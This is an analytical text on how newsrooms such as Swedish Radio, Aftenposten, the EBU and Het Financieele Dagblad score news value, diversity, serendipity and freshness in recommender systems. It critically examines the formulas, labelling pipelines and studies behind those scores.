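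Big news also attracts people whatever its rating. The figure covers stories that scored high on both scales, so it doesn't separate the effect of the SR values from that of the event's importance. Reporters may also have put more work into the opening seconds of stories they expected to do well. And since editors can change ratings after publication, they may sometimes have raised a story's rating because it was already popular.

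SR could find out more by ranking the clips without SR values for a random group of listeners and comparing that group with the rest. To learn whether people prefer clips with high SR values, it would have to compare clips with the same news value in the same position. Even a clear result would only show what is popular. If SR dropped its public service criteria whenever they failed to raise listening, it would be back to ranking by clicks. A report from a community that SR rarely covers may be worth a high place even if SR loses some listeners as a result.

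### Svenska Dagbladet's scale from 1 to 5

Svenska Dagbladet, a Stockholm newspaper where Zachrison had once been managing editor, developed a simpler scheme in 2015. Fredric Karén, then its editor-in-chief, describes journalists sitting around a table with sticky notes and rating the worth of news stories from 1 to 5. A terror attack and a minor traffic accident were easy to compare, but stories in the middle of the scale were harder to rate. The journalists gave 3.5 to a 4% fall in the stock market, 2.5 to the opening of a Strindberg play at the Royal Theatre, and 4.0 to a proposal by the prime minister for more surveillance cameras in central Stockholm.

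An investor might well reverse the order of the cameras and the stock market. Colleagues can see the number and argue about it, which they can't do with an editor's gut feeling. But it doesn't show whether the cameras got 4.0 because they would affect many people, because they raised a privacy question or because the prime minister was involved. SR's separate ratings show more of the reasoning.

Journalists at Svenska Dagbladet also set a short, medium or long lifetime for each story, and software combined the two ratings into a score for the front page. *Meet the Swedish newspaper editor who put an algorithm in charge*, an interview with Karén by Storybench, adds that the ranking could respond to clicks, reading time and the new subscriptions a story brought in. Karén writes that the newspaper also tested changes and personalised content for groups of readers without the editorial staff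 knowing.

Karén credits the system with freeing time for reporting. It cut the time needed to build a large package of stories on the homepage from 15 to 20 minutes to about 20 seconds. The newspaper won more prizes than ever and had the second-best financial result in its history. But it had also cut its print costs and, as Karén admitted to Storybench, reduced the size of its newsroom. The ratings alone can't explain the prizes and profits, and some of the time they saved may have made up for the loss of staff.

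### Aftenposten's mix of ratings and clicks

Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper owned, like Svenska Dagbladet, by Schibsted, went further in combining ratings with reader behaviour. In *Front Page Reinvented*, its development editor, Eirik Winsnes, explains why, using two typical readers. In a normal week, Frode visits twice, sees 15 headlines and reads one article, while Anna visits 20 times, sees 300 headlines and reads 15 articles. If both get the same front page, Anna keeps seeing stories she already knows and Frode misses the important ones.

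In the design Winsnes describes, journalists gave each story a news value and a lifetime. One feed ranked fresh, important stories by news value and time of publication. Other feeds ranked stories by popularity, conversions or personal relevance, and a "blender" combined the feeds into a front page of 62 stories.

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, whose live experiment took place at Aftenposten, gives the formula that the newspaper used for automatic positions in late 2023. Each part runs from 0 to 100:

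Score = 0.50 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × performance

Popularity is based on recent clicks, and performance is based on the article's click-through rate on the front page. The journalists' news value affects only the recency component, which also depends on the time of publication. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* tested a personalised version of the formula on half of the readers. In that version, predicted personal interest had a weight of 0.20, and the weight of recency fell to 0.20.

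Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new story about a change to legal aid scores 10 for popularity, 100 for recency and 10 for performance. Under the formula without personal interest, its total is 5 + 25 + 2.5 = 32.5. An older celebrity interview that scores 80 for popularity, 20 for recency and 80 for performance gets 40 + 5 + 20 = 65. The legal aid story already has the highest possible recency score, so no news value could raise it above the interview.

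During the experiment, Schibsted's product managers wrote that news value had significant weight and would bring big stories to people with no interest in the topic, such as news of an invasion of Ukraine to football fans. The formula supports this for an invasion because huge numbers of people click on the news about it. An important story that few people click on depends mostly on the positions that editors fill by hand, which during the experiment were the top four and another three or four further down. Editors also decided which articles the software could choose from.

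Editors later filled fewer positions. GXpress' *Filtered content for you… even if you're in a minority* (2025) reports that they chose three of the 100 front-page items and that the weight of the personal signal had risen to 40%. If the other weights shrank in proportion, the weight of recency fell to 15%. A Schibsted data analyst told The Fix for *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* (2025) that journalists could still assign news values, but a newspaper can keep such ratings while gradually reducing their influence.

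Aftenposten made the change because its average reader is a 55-year-old man, and ranking by total clicks favoured what men of about that age liked. Giving each article the same news value for every reader wouldn't solve this, since civic relevance can differ between readers.

### How scoring changed the work

At SR, the ratings affected journalists as well as playlists. Zachrison welcomed the debates they caused, in which editors asked why an investigation was only "standard" after months of work and whether they could develop it into a "large" story. The first question is a little worrying, because a story doesn't become more important to the public when it takes longer to produce. The second is better if it leads editors to find out that the story affects more people, but worse if they just make it sound bigger.

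SR's own evaluation found that reporters left the office more often, and independent research supports this. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography based on fieldwork at SR between 2018 and 2023, describes reporters who spent less time at their desks and used sound creatively to convey place and presence, a quality it calls "radiophonic authenticity". It concludes that the rating categories changed the organisation more than the sorting did, by making some kinds of work more valuable than others and by producing data that managers could use to continually check the work and intervene.

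It is hard to say whether these reporters were improving their journalism or chasing points, since the same behaviour can do both. If a reporter drives to the village with the threatened health centre and finds a patient whom nobody at the press conference mentioned, SR gets a higher score and a better story. If the reporter only records the church bells, the score may rise almost as much. Rolandsson's doctoral thesis (2023) on playlist journalism at SR describes managers who thought digital listeners were distracted and encouraged shorter, more direct clips with more appealing background sound. He argues that this often blurred the line between public service and commercial news work. SR was also moving its news into digital clips during these years, so the ratings were probably not the only cause of the reporters' behaviour.

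Managers also found other uses for the ratings. Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby (2022), in *Managing Public Service*, observed the project and interviewed managers. Outwardly, its purpose was to sort news automatically, but the managers came to see the data as a kind of capital, which they could use to learn how the organisation worked, audit its activities and standardise how journalists valued news. These goals emerged as the project went on.

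Written ratings let colleagues challenge an editor's judgement, but they also let managers count how often a local desk sent someone out of the office. Some checking is reasonable at a publicly funded broadcaster. But an editor who expects managers to compare desks has a reason to be generous with SR values, and generous ratings are less useful for ranking. Carina Tenor sees a similar tension across the traditional Swedish news industry. In an article from Karlstad University about her doctoral thesis, she compares journalists to nurses and teachers, whose professional ideals don't always show up in measurable data.

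### Labour and consistency

Rating clips takes little time. SR produces about 360 clips a day, according to the Reuters Institute's *How Swedish Radio balances AI and journalism without falling for hype*. If each took half a minute to rate, the total would be three hours a day, or five to six minutes for each of SR's 33 newsrooms. Ordering 40 playlists by hand all day takes much longer. Most of the work is in agreeing on what the levels mean, training people to use them and correcting the ratings as events develop.

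Other publishers have tried to avoid even this work. Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024) describes a method that infers a story's importance from how long editors kept it in a prominent position on the homepage. Editors spend no extra time on this, but the method records only their decision and not their reasons. The Norwegian local news group Amedia relies less on editors' judgement. In *Trusting the machine*, it describes how software orders front pages to maximise consumption, except for stories that editors pin in place. Newsrooms also have a tool for boosting the few stories they consider critical. YepNews explains that some European public broadcasters instead use a language model to look for public service values in articles.

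Consistency is harder to achieve than speed. SR wants all its local stations to apply one standard, but it leaves the ratings to local desks because they know their audiences and because this should reduce bias towards the big cities. These aims are compatible as long as each desk fills only its own playlist. If a desk doubles the points of every story, the order in its playlist stays the same, at least when scores fall by a fixed percentage, as in the example above. In a national playlist, that desk's stories would push out stories from other desks.

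SR could correct for this by adjusting each desk's scores to the same average, but then stories about a real disaster would lose points because the local desk had rated many stories highly that week. It would be safer to have several desks rate the same clips independently and then discuss the largest differences. If SR kept the results out of staff evaluations, editors would have less reason to defend high ratings they didn't believe in.

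## Labelling viewpoints, voices and public value by machine

Editors at Swedish Radio can rate every clip because there are only about 360 a day. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) reports that A European Perspective, a news exchange between public broadcasters, takes in about 2,000 stories a day. At that scale, software has to do most of the labelling, and its mistakes affect every metric that uses the labels.

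Random labelling errors can hide a large bias. Suppose two parties get equal numbers of mentions in the candidate pool, but one of them gets 80% of the mentions in a recommended list. If the software mistakes each party for the other 30% of the time, it will measure that party's share of the list as 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Its measured share of the pool will still be 50%. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between list and pool falls from 0.073 to 0.011, so the list seems much more balanced than it is.

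### Five steps from text to label

Vrijenhoek describes the software that labelled the MSN News articles for the MIND scores. It first estimated each article's difficulty with a reading ease test, which considers only the length of sentences and words. The usual formula is:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Easier texts score higher, and most texts score between 0 and 100. "The bank cut its repo rate" scores 102, while "Grandmother's vegetarian lasagne is delicious" scores −52, although far more people would understand the second sentence. Whole articles get less extreme scores, but the formula still doesn't measure what readers need to know beforehand. This is a serious gap in a label meant to help match articles to each reader's knowledge of a subject.

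Next, the software grouped articles into stories, which the fragmentation metric needs. It compared the words of articles published within three days of each other and gave more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Vrijenhoek and colleagues had suggested the three-day window to reduce computation, not because news stories last three days. If a trial resumes after a two-week break, the software may treat the new reports as a different story. A reader who gets an old report and one who gets a new report would then appear to have seen different stories. The software could also merge reports of two separate floods in the same week into one story.

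Vrijenhoek and colleagues measured activation using sentiment scores from a program called TextBlob. Psychologists distinguish between valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how strongly it moves someone to act). The researchers wanted to measure arousal but used the strength of valence as a proxy. A recipe that calls a soup wonderful, perfect and delicious would therefore count as highly activating. "Meet at the town hall at six to stop the vote" would score about 0 because it contains no emotional words. A column that praises farmers and condemns ministers could also score near 0 because its positive and negative words cancel out.

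In the last two steps, the software picked out the names of people and organisations and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to find politicians and parties. It accepted approximate matches, so it could mistake a dentist for a politician with a similar name. A bigger problem is that an article can mention a politician without expressing the politician's view. A column attacking the environment minister over the farm-emissions law would count towards the minister's party, while if the economist's argument against the law named no politicians, it wouldn't count towards any party.

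### Minority voices without a Wikipedia page

The software counts a named person as a minority voice if they have no Wikipedia page, which measures obscurity rather than minority status. A police spokesman, a school principal and a raffle winner would usually count as minority voices, while Barack Obama would not. A migrant worker who spoke anonymously for fear of losing her job wouldn't count at all, because the software only detects names.

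The proxy might still be useful if people from minorities were much less likely than others to have a page. Suppose a set of articles names 100 people, 20 of them from minorities, and that 60% of the minority group and 50% of the others have no page. The software would label 12 + 40 = 52 people as minority voices, but only 23% of them would be from minorities, compared with 20% if people were chosen at random. A recommender built to increase this score would mostly promote stories about unknown people, such as reports of local accidents and court cases.

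Vrijenhoek calls the pipeline an imperfect approximation. Its purpose was to demonstrate the metrics, not to find the best way to label articles. The researchers had no correct labels to compare with the software's, so they couldn't tell how often it was wrong.

### Guessing ethnicity and gender from names

Software can also guess people's ethnicity and gender from their names. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found no method that covered all minority characteristics or worked consistently well. Gender classifiers usually allow only two answers and often misclassify transgender people. Ethnicity classifiers treat ethnicity as an objective fact, although it is largely a social category.

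Names also reveal some groups much more than others. A program might recognise a Turkish surname in a German newspaper but miss a Black American called James Wilson, and it can't tell from a name whether someone is disabled or gay. A recommender that relied on names would favour minorities whose names stand out. The newsroom would end up with a list of people searchable by presumed ethnicity, which could cause harm if it leaked, whether or not the guesses were right.

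It would be safer to use only what people say about themselves, in the article or when a reporter asks. This would leave gaps, since articles tend to mention someone's background only when it is part of the story. For example, this method would probably miss a doctor with Turkish parents who comments on a flu outbreak.

### Frames as a stand-in for viewpoints

Some researchers label an article's frame instead of its viewpoint. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* uses 15 frames, including economic, morality, and crime and punishment, which other researchers had developed for American coverage of immigration, tobacco and same-sex marriage. A language model trained on American articles labelled each article with its main frame. Its labels matched human labels on 67% of American test articles and 53% of 300 Brazilian articles. A simple baseline reached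 23% on the Brazilian articles.

The researchers then applied the model to about 65,000 Brazilian and 21,000 Danish articles, with some odd results. It gave the political frame to less than 1% of the Brazilian articles, although about 4% came from the politics section. It gave the morality frame to a third of the articles from Ekstra Bladet. It never chose "other", which people had used for about 13% of the 300 test articles. The test articles all came from the politics and economics sections, so some difference is expected, but model errors probably contributed. The paper warns that such errors may distort its diversity scores.

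In *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025), two master's students, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, labelled the 300 articles. Their final agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was this high partly because they discussed difficult cases after each round and often fell back on general frames. They disagreed on one headline about "bolsas", which can mean scholarships or stock exchanges. The Brazilian student knew that access to scholarships was a major issue in Brazil and chose the policy frame, while the Portuguese student thought of the stock exchange and chose the economic frame.

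Even a perfect frame label wouldn't identify an article's viewpoint. Two articles could both have an economic frame but support opposite sides, if one covered what the farm-emissions law would cost and the other what it would save. Daffara and colleagues cite a study of migration news in which the cultural identity frame was only slightly more common in liberal texts. When the researchers split the frame in two, texts that celebrated cultural diversity were clearly liberal and texts that described a threat to national cohesion were clearly conservative. These narrower frames are much better at distinguishing viewpoints on migration, but they wouldn't help with articles about taxes.

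Developers can also ask a current language model which side an article takes, without using frames or counting politicians. They still have to decide which sides there are and have people check the answers.

### The Public Service Algorithm

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, planned an algorithm based on public service values its members agreed on in 2012. The resulting Public Service Algorithm uses a language model to give each story 0 to 5 points for cross-border relevance, forward-looking reporting, diversity and in-depth analysis. The model generates an explanation before it generates a score.

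Each value has a checklist of five items, each worth one point. For diversity, a story gets one point for focusing on an ethnic or linguistic minority, one for a disadvantaged age group or a disability, and one for a gender or sexual minority. The other two points are for including a personal view or testimony, and for explaining why a group is vulnerable or how an issue affects an under-reported community.

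A thorough investigation into discrimination against Roma tenants would normally get three points. To get all five, it would also have to focus on disability and sexual orientation, for example. The score therefore depends more on how many kinds of minority a story covers than on how well it covers them.

Mel and Noir tested the algorithm on 30 articles, all translated into English. They compared the ratings of 27 editors with those of eight language models. To check the editors' agreement, they used an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if ratings differ only because the articles do. They calculated it for the average of the whole panel, which can be reliable even when individual editors disagree, because their differences partly cancel out. For a panel of k editors, the reliability of a single editor is:

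Single editor = panel / [k − (k − 1) × panel]

Mel and Noir left out editors who had rated too few articles. The last two columns show the result for panels of 10 and 20 editors.

| Value | Panel average | One editor, panel of 10 | One editor, panel of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Diversity | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
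| Forward-looking reporting | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Anything below 0.5 is poor by the guidelines that Mel and Noir use. One editor's diversity ratings averaged 0.18 and another's averaged 3.2, although not all editors rated the same articles. An editor's correction to the algorithm's debatable diversity score may therefore be debatable too.

The two best language models, Qwen 72B and Mistral NeMo, each chose four of the five articles that the editors had rated highest on average. The other six models chose two or three of them. Five random picks would include fewer than one on average, so even the weakest models did better than chance. But a good overall ranking can hide errors on individual values. The models tended to give lower diversity scores than the editors did, and Mel and Noir suggest that they may have missed groups or voices that the text didn't make explicit. Simple agreement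 would be a poor test for this value, since a program that always answered 0 would match 55% of the editors' diversity ratings.

All eight models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably follow the checklists better, but they still couldn't settle the editors' disagreements about what counts as diverse or forward-looking.

YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* explains that editors can see the criteria and adjust the scores, and that their corrections help improve the system. The broadcasters are also testing the algorithm to preselect stories for the YEP News website. If editors mostly look at the highest-ranked stories, they will notice scores that are too high much more often than scores that are too low. To find good stories that the algorithm scored too low, they would need to regularly check a random sample of low-scoring stories.

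YEP News uses a separate Constructive News Algorithm, which looks for stories that offer solutions, include diverse perspectives and support democratic dialogue. Its developers trained it on thousands of articles rated by journalism experts and report an accuracy of about 88%. How good this is depends on the share of test articles that were constructive. If 85% of them weren't, a program that labelled every article "not constructive" would be 85% accurate.

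### Asking citizens what matters

Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, propose asking a representative sample of Australians, rather than editors, which news has public value. They plan to collect a month of articles from news.com.au, a popular commercial site, and group them by headline features. These include how often Wikipedia users look up the people named, how emotional the wording is, and how unusual the combination of words is. Survey participants will rate articles from every group for personal and public interest. A model will then learn how the ratings relate to the headline features and the participants' characteristics, and use this to score new articles.

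Unlike the Dutch broadcaster's daily survey, this method doesn't depend on people having already seen the item. It could also preserve disagreement by keeping separate scores for groups of citizens with different priorities. But Meese and Herbertson hadn't run the survey when they published the method, so its accuracy is unknown.

The headline features may be its weakest part. "Council to close two clinics" and "Council to replace two benches" name nobody famous and have similar wording, so a model that used only these features might give them similar scores. Participants would see the difference immediately. A language model that read the articles could probably apply the participants' ratings to new stories more accurately. People may also say a story is important because they think they should, and Meese and Herbertson expect some people to value stories they wouldn't want to read.

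### How to check a label

A newsroom can start by having several people independently label the same articles. If their labels differ, the definition may need work, or they may disagree about the value itself. Daffara and colleagues kept the two students' labels separate and compared the software's labels with each student's instead of combining them into one set. A newsroom could do the same to find out whose judgement its software matches most closely.

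When people agree well enough on the labels, the newsroom can compare the software's labels with theirs and with a simple baseline, such as always choosing the most common label. It also needs to check whether the errors fall mainly on one group or party. Suppose the software finds 95% of the mentions of two large parties but only 50% of the mentions of a small one, perhaps because few of its politicians are in Wikidata. If the small party has 10% of all mentions, the software finds 90.5% overall, which seems good. But if a deliberative recommender gave the parties equal shares by the software's count, the representation score would show perfect balance while the small party actually got 49% of the mentions and each of the others about 26%.

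A random sample of 200 articles might contain only about 20 that mention the small party, too few for a reliable estimate of the error rate for that party. The newsroom should add more of these articles to the sample and report the errors for each party separately.

Researchers should also check whether readers perceive what a label is meant to describe. Activation, for example, is supposed to describe an article's effect on its readers, which sentiment software doesn't measure. Researchers could ask people whether an article made them want to do something and compare the answers with the sentiment score. For viewpoints, they could ask supporters of different parties which side an article takes. If those supporters disagree, the software may still match the editors' labels, but the recommendations won't seem balanced to everyone.

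### What public datasets leave out

Researchers outside news organisations mostly have to work with public datasets. In a review of research from 2022 to 2024, van Drunen and Vrijenhoek found 171 papers that built and tested a news recommender. Four news datasets appeared often:

| Dataset | Source | Papers | Period | Full text | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | MSN News | 98 | 6 weeks, 2019 | No | 30% |
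| Adressa | Norwegian local newspaper | 31 | 3 months, 2017 | No | About 60% |
| EB-NeRD | Ekstra Bladet | 9 | 6 weeks, 2023 | Yes | 22% |
| Globo | Brazilian news portal | 6 | 16 days, 2017 | No | – |

None of the four datasets has viewpoint labels, so researchers have to produce their own, and only EB-NeRD includes the text they would need. MIND and Adressa originally had links to the articles, but these no longer work. Someone who downloads MIND today can't repeat the labelling behind its DART scores without finding the articles elsewhere.

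MIND's categories are also a poor fit for political research. Vrijenhoek notes that it has separate categories for films, music, television and entertainment, which together make up less than a tenth of its articles. All its political news is in one subcategory, which doesn't distinguish between parties. Most of this news is American, so a recommender developed with MIND learns from coverage of a country with two main parties. It may not work well in the Netherlands, for instance, where many parties sit in parliament.

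The datasets also cover short periods without important elections. Ekstra Bladet avoided election periods because elections could make readers behave unusually. Yet van Drunen and Vrijenhoek cite a study which found that the newspaper's recommenders increased the amount of soft news people read during an earlier Danish election. Public data can't show whether a new design would avoid this. MIND also can't show whether people become more tolerant or better informed over several months, because its user codes reset after 24 hours.

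Researchers can't tell whether a recommender works as well for minorities as for other readers, because the datasets contain little or nothing about who the readers are. EB-NeRD records gender for only 7% of users and age for 3%. More detail would let researchers test this, but it would also expose the reading habits of people who may have good reasons to keep them private.

Some newer data is more suitable. NPR, a Brazilian dataset designed for research on normative diversity, has 148,099 articles, including the 300 that the two students labelled. But those 300 are only 0.2% of the total, and most of NPR's categories are Brazilian states rather than topics.

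No single dataset could solve the problem, because parties, minorities and public debates differ between countries and change over time. Publishers also have little reason to pay for data that others will use. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that European governments should therefore support public datasets, since the European Convention on Human Rights obliges them to guarantee media diversity.

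## Serendipity, freshness and coverage at a Dutch financial newspaper

Software can measure some editorial values without knowing an article's viewpoint. It can measure a recommendation list's freshness using only publication times and earlier versions of the list, and it can measure coverage, or how much of a newspaper's output reaches readers, from a record of what the site showed them. Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), the Dutch financial daily, measured freshness and coverage in two early live tests. It also tried to measure serendipity, which is much harder.

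### New, unusual and welcome

An article is novel to anyone who hasn't seen it before, so almost everything in a newspaper is novel each morning. *News Recommender System* (2020) gives the example of a story a reader has never heard of, on a topic that doesn't interest them. The story is novel but not serendipitous. It would be serendipitous if it interested the reader enough to change their attitude to the topic.

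Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, interviewed 17 people in Belgium about things they had discovered through services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix. They concluded that a serendipitous encounter has to feel lucky, refreshing and enriching. In a follow-up, *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) distinguish two ways an item can be refreshing. It can be new to the person, or it can differ from their usual taste. A song can be new to a listener but typical of what they play, or familiar but very different from their usual taste. Similarly, a report on last night's match is new to a football fan but not at all unusual.

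People also want serendipity for different reasons. *Toward the Next Generation of News Recommender Systems* (2021) suggests reserving part of the list for articles that bring joy and surprise, such as one with a beautiful photograph, so that the news doesn't just scare people. A public broadcaster might hope that a football fan discovers an interest in housing policy. A recommender that achieves one of these goals could fail at the other.

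### Three ways to measure a welcome surprise

*Uncovering Recommendation Serendipity with Objective Data-driven Factor Investigation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 articles and found that unexpectedness was the most common component of serendipity. Researchers calculated it in very different ways. Some counted unpopular or random items as unexpected, some counted items unlike the user's profile, and others counted items that a simple baseline system would not have recommended.

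The organisers of the Danish contest used the most direct method, which is to measure how much an article differs from what the reader has read before. This method works with old records and needs no survey, but it gives random articles high scores even if they bore or annoy the reader.

A second method combines unexpectedness with relevance, which *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (2018) treats as the two basic requirements. But developers often estimate relevance, like unexpectedness, from similarity to past reading, so, as Binst and colleagues point out, an article has to be both like and unlike what the reader knows. If an article's similarity to past reading is s and the system multiplies relevance (s) by unexpectedness (1 − s), the result is 0.09 when s is 0.9, 0.25 when s is 0.5 and 0.09 when s is 0.1. The formula therefore picks moderately similar articles, whether or not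 readers like them.

*A Serendipity Model For News Recommendation* (Jenders, Lindhauer and colleagues, 2015) instead looked for surprise inside the article. The software first removed articles with little resemblance to the one the person was reading, to keep out irrelevant suggestions. It identified each article's main topics and gave a high score to articles whose topics rarely appear together. The paper's example of a good suggestion for someone reading about Turkey's bid to join the EU is an article arguing that MTV Turkey ties the country more closely to the West than membership ever would.

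They then asked 27 people, all with an academic background in the natural sciences, whether they were positively surprised by suggestions based on five New York Times articles. Unusual combinations of topics did significantly better than articles chosen to be as far as possible from the original topic. But a standard ranking by similarity did about as well as the unusual combinations. People can apparently be pleasantly surprised by an article close to one they have just read, which a distance formula would miss.

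The third method is to ask readers, but their answers depend on how the questions are worded. ResQue, a widely used questionnaire about recommenders, has no question about serendipity. Its developers suggest using the novelty questions instead, because they thought users would confuse the two. Binst and Smets object that these questions can't distinguish a welcome discovery from something merely unfamiliar. They wrote a new questionnaire and revised it over 27 interviews. Some people didn't understand "novel" and others took "new" to mean unusual, so the final version asks about items they "had not seen before". But none of the 27 tried it on a news site. A newsroom also can't ask every reader about every list, so it would mainly use such a survey to check whether a formula that doesn't require asking readers agrees with what they report.

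### Navigable surprise

In *Enabling Serendipitous News Discovery Experiences by Designing for Navigable Surprise*, Kiddle, Welbers and colleagues (2023) argue that people enjoy surprises more when they have some control over them. They start from the older idea of "reliable surprise". Someone who buys a mainstream newspaper doesn't know what will be in it but can be fairly sure it won't contain fringe opinions. A recommender can give readers more control while they read.

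Kiddle and colleagues compare the reader to a navigator in fog who can't see far ahead but can keep correcting course. The system should ask for a reaction to only one item at a time and respond immediately, as TikTok does when someone swipes a video away. If readers chose "politics" or "sport" in advance, they would know too well what to expect. The system would therefore give heavy weight to what interests the reader at that moment and add articles that combine topics in unexpected ways.

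Kiddle and colleagues had not tested this proposal, and they acknowledge that it could make people more passive and more dependent on algorithms. It also relies on the same signals as ranking by clicks. If a reader swipes away a report on pension reform because they are tired, the system may learn to show fewer such reports.

### FD's four values

Lu, Dumitrache and Graus (2020), in *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks*, describe the two studies at FD, where all three worked. They turned four of the newspaper's values into metrics:

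| What FD wanted | Metric | How Lu and colleagues calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| More varied reading | Diversity | Average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of articles in a list |
| Timely, fresh news | Dynamism | Articles that were not in the previous version of the list / length of the list |
| The ability to surprise readers | Serendipity | Comparison of each article with the reader's past seven days of reading, averaged over the list |
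| Wider use of what FD publishes | Coverage | Articles that appear in lists / articles published that day |

The diversity metric is the usual intra-list distance. FD's recommender ranked the past week's articles by predicted interest, and engineers retrained it every night on the previous seven days of clicks. In the month-long first study, Lu and colleagues compared the top five recommendations for each of 115 readers with the five articles editors highlighted on the front page. The editors changed their selection 377 times, about 12 times a day.

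| Diversity by | Editors | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Section | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Tags | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| Author | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Words | 0.12 | 0.14 |

If each article belongs to one section, a list of five articles split three to two between two sections scores 0.6, the same as the editors' average. A list with three articles from one section and one each from two others scores 0.7. The recommender's advantage therefore amounted to about one extra section per list. It did worse on authors because an author's name was one of its best predictors of clicks, so it tended to suggest writers people already read.

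All four differences were statistically significant, even the tiny one for tags, which is not surprising with more than 43,000 personalised lists. The test also treated these lists as independent, although many were nearly the same as the reader's previous one, so the results probably looked more certain than they were.

The serendipity result is doubtful for another reason. Lu and colleagues define serendipity as a balance between usefulness and unexpectedness, following *Beyond Accuracy* (Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach, 2010), but the calculation they describe only compares articles with the reader's history. They count a lower score as more serendipitous for tags and authors, which favours the editors (0.18 against 0.21, and 0.22 against 0.28), but a higher score as more serendipitous for the words of the articles, which favours the recommender (0.77 against 0.70). If all these scores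 measure similarity to past reading, as the description suggests, the editors' lists were more surprising on words too. One would expect this, since the recommender was meant to find articles that matched a reader's habits. Without a consistent scale, the study doesn't support its conclusion that the recommendations were more serendipitous.

### Two verdicts on freshness

If two of the five articles in an updated list are new, its dynamism is 0.4. Whether the editors or the recommender had fresher lists depended on when Lu and colleagues took their measurements:

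| List | Time of measurement | Dynamism | New articles per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | When editors changed their list | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| Recommender | When editors changed their list | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Recommender | When the recommender changed its list | 0.42 | 2.1 |

Whenever the editors updated their selection, it had changed by definition, while a reader's personal list might still be the same and score 0. When Lu and colleagues instead counted every change to the personal lists, they left out the periods when those lists stayed the same, and the recommender seemed fresher than the editors' selection.

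Counting new articles per day would be fairer, and the published figures allow a rough estimate. The editors made 377 updates with an average of 1.6 new articles each, or about 20 new articles a day. The recommender produced 38,343 lists for 115 readers, or about 11 lists per reader per day. With an average of 2.1 new articles per list, each reader got about 22 a day. By this count, the two were about equally fresh. The measurements at the editors' update times probably missed articles that entered and left a personal list between updates.

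Dynamism also measures turnover, not the age of the articles. If a recommender replaces five articles from last Tuesday with five from last Wednesday, it scores 1. If editors keep a story about a bank's collapse at the top all afternoon because nothing more important has happened, that position adds nothing to their score. A newsroom that wants timely news should also measure how old the articles are.

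### Coverage and reading habits

FD published about 70 articles a day. Over the day, the editors' highlighted list covered 30% of them (about 21), and an individual reader's top five recommendations covered 12% (about 8). The 115 readers' lists together covered 77%, so a specialised article was more likely to reach somebody through the recommendations than through the editors' list.

The 77% coverage is less impressive than it looks, because coverage rises with the number of readers. If each of the 115 readers had received a random 12% of the articles, virtually every article would have reached someone. The metric also counts an article shown to one person the same as one shown to everyone, so high coverage can occur alongside high fragmentation.

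Lu and colleagues also compared what the 115 readers clicked in July, before they had the recommender, with what they clicked in August. Their reading became more varied by section (0.48 to 0.51), tags (0.62 to 0.67) and author (0.58 to 0.62), and together they read 82% of the articles, up from 76%. Their reading became slightly less varied when measured by the words in the articles.

Lu and colleagues attribute these changes to the recommender, but there was no control group of similar readers without it, and the news in August may have differed from the news in July. The details don't fit their explanation very well either. Recommended lists had less variety of authors than the editors' lists, yet people read a greater variety of authors in August. The reverse was true for variety of words. The recommender may still have helped, for example by giving people more places to click.

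### Ranking newer articles higher

In the second study, FD built one of the values into the ranking. Developers, data scientists and journalists had agreed that freshness and surprise were important and technically feasible. They chose freshness because it seemed less likely to make the recommendations worse. It was also easy to calculate for each article separately. Diversity and coverage depend on the other articles in the list or on other readers' lists, and calculating them would have slowed down the page.

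From November 25 to December 4, 2019, Lu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 readers to the ordinary recommender or to a version that re-ranked its articles with this formula:

Score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × freshness

Freshness = 1 − 1 / [1 + log(1 + h)]

Here h is the number of hours between the start of the study and the article's publication. This is an odd choice, because the advantage of a new article shrinks as the study goes on. With natural logarithms, the formula gives these results:

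| Published | Freshness | Gain over an article published a day earlier |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | – |
| After 1 day | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| After 2 days | 0.796 | 0.033 |
| After 9 days | 0.843 | 0.003 |

By the ninth day, being a day newer added less than 0.002 to an article's total score, which would hardly ever change its position. The formula also can't handle articles published an hour or more before the study began, although the recommender normally considered a week's worth of articles. FD's engineers must have dealt with these in some other way. Swedish Radio's approach of lowering a story's score as it ages avoids both problems.

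Dynamism rose from 0.946 to 0.980. Both scores are much higher than any in the first study, so Lu and colleagues probably calculated dynamism differently, and the high starting score left little room for improvement. Coverage didn't change significantly, and diversity rose slightly, from 0.085 to 0.092. All these figures describe the lists that readers received. Lu and colleagues conclude that they steered people towards more dynamic reading, but they don't report whether people in the re-ranked group read newer articles.

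They measured accuracy by NDCG, which is high when the articles people click are near the top of the list. NDCG rose from 0.537 to 0.557 in a front-page box of articles from the past 24 hours. It fell from 0.547 to 0.534 in a box of articles that readers might have missed during the week, and from 0.498 to 0.474 on a separate page with all the recommendations. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues conclude that freshness did not reduce accuracy. The results are also compatible with a small loss, such as the 5% fall on the separate page.

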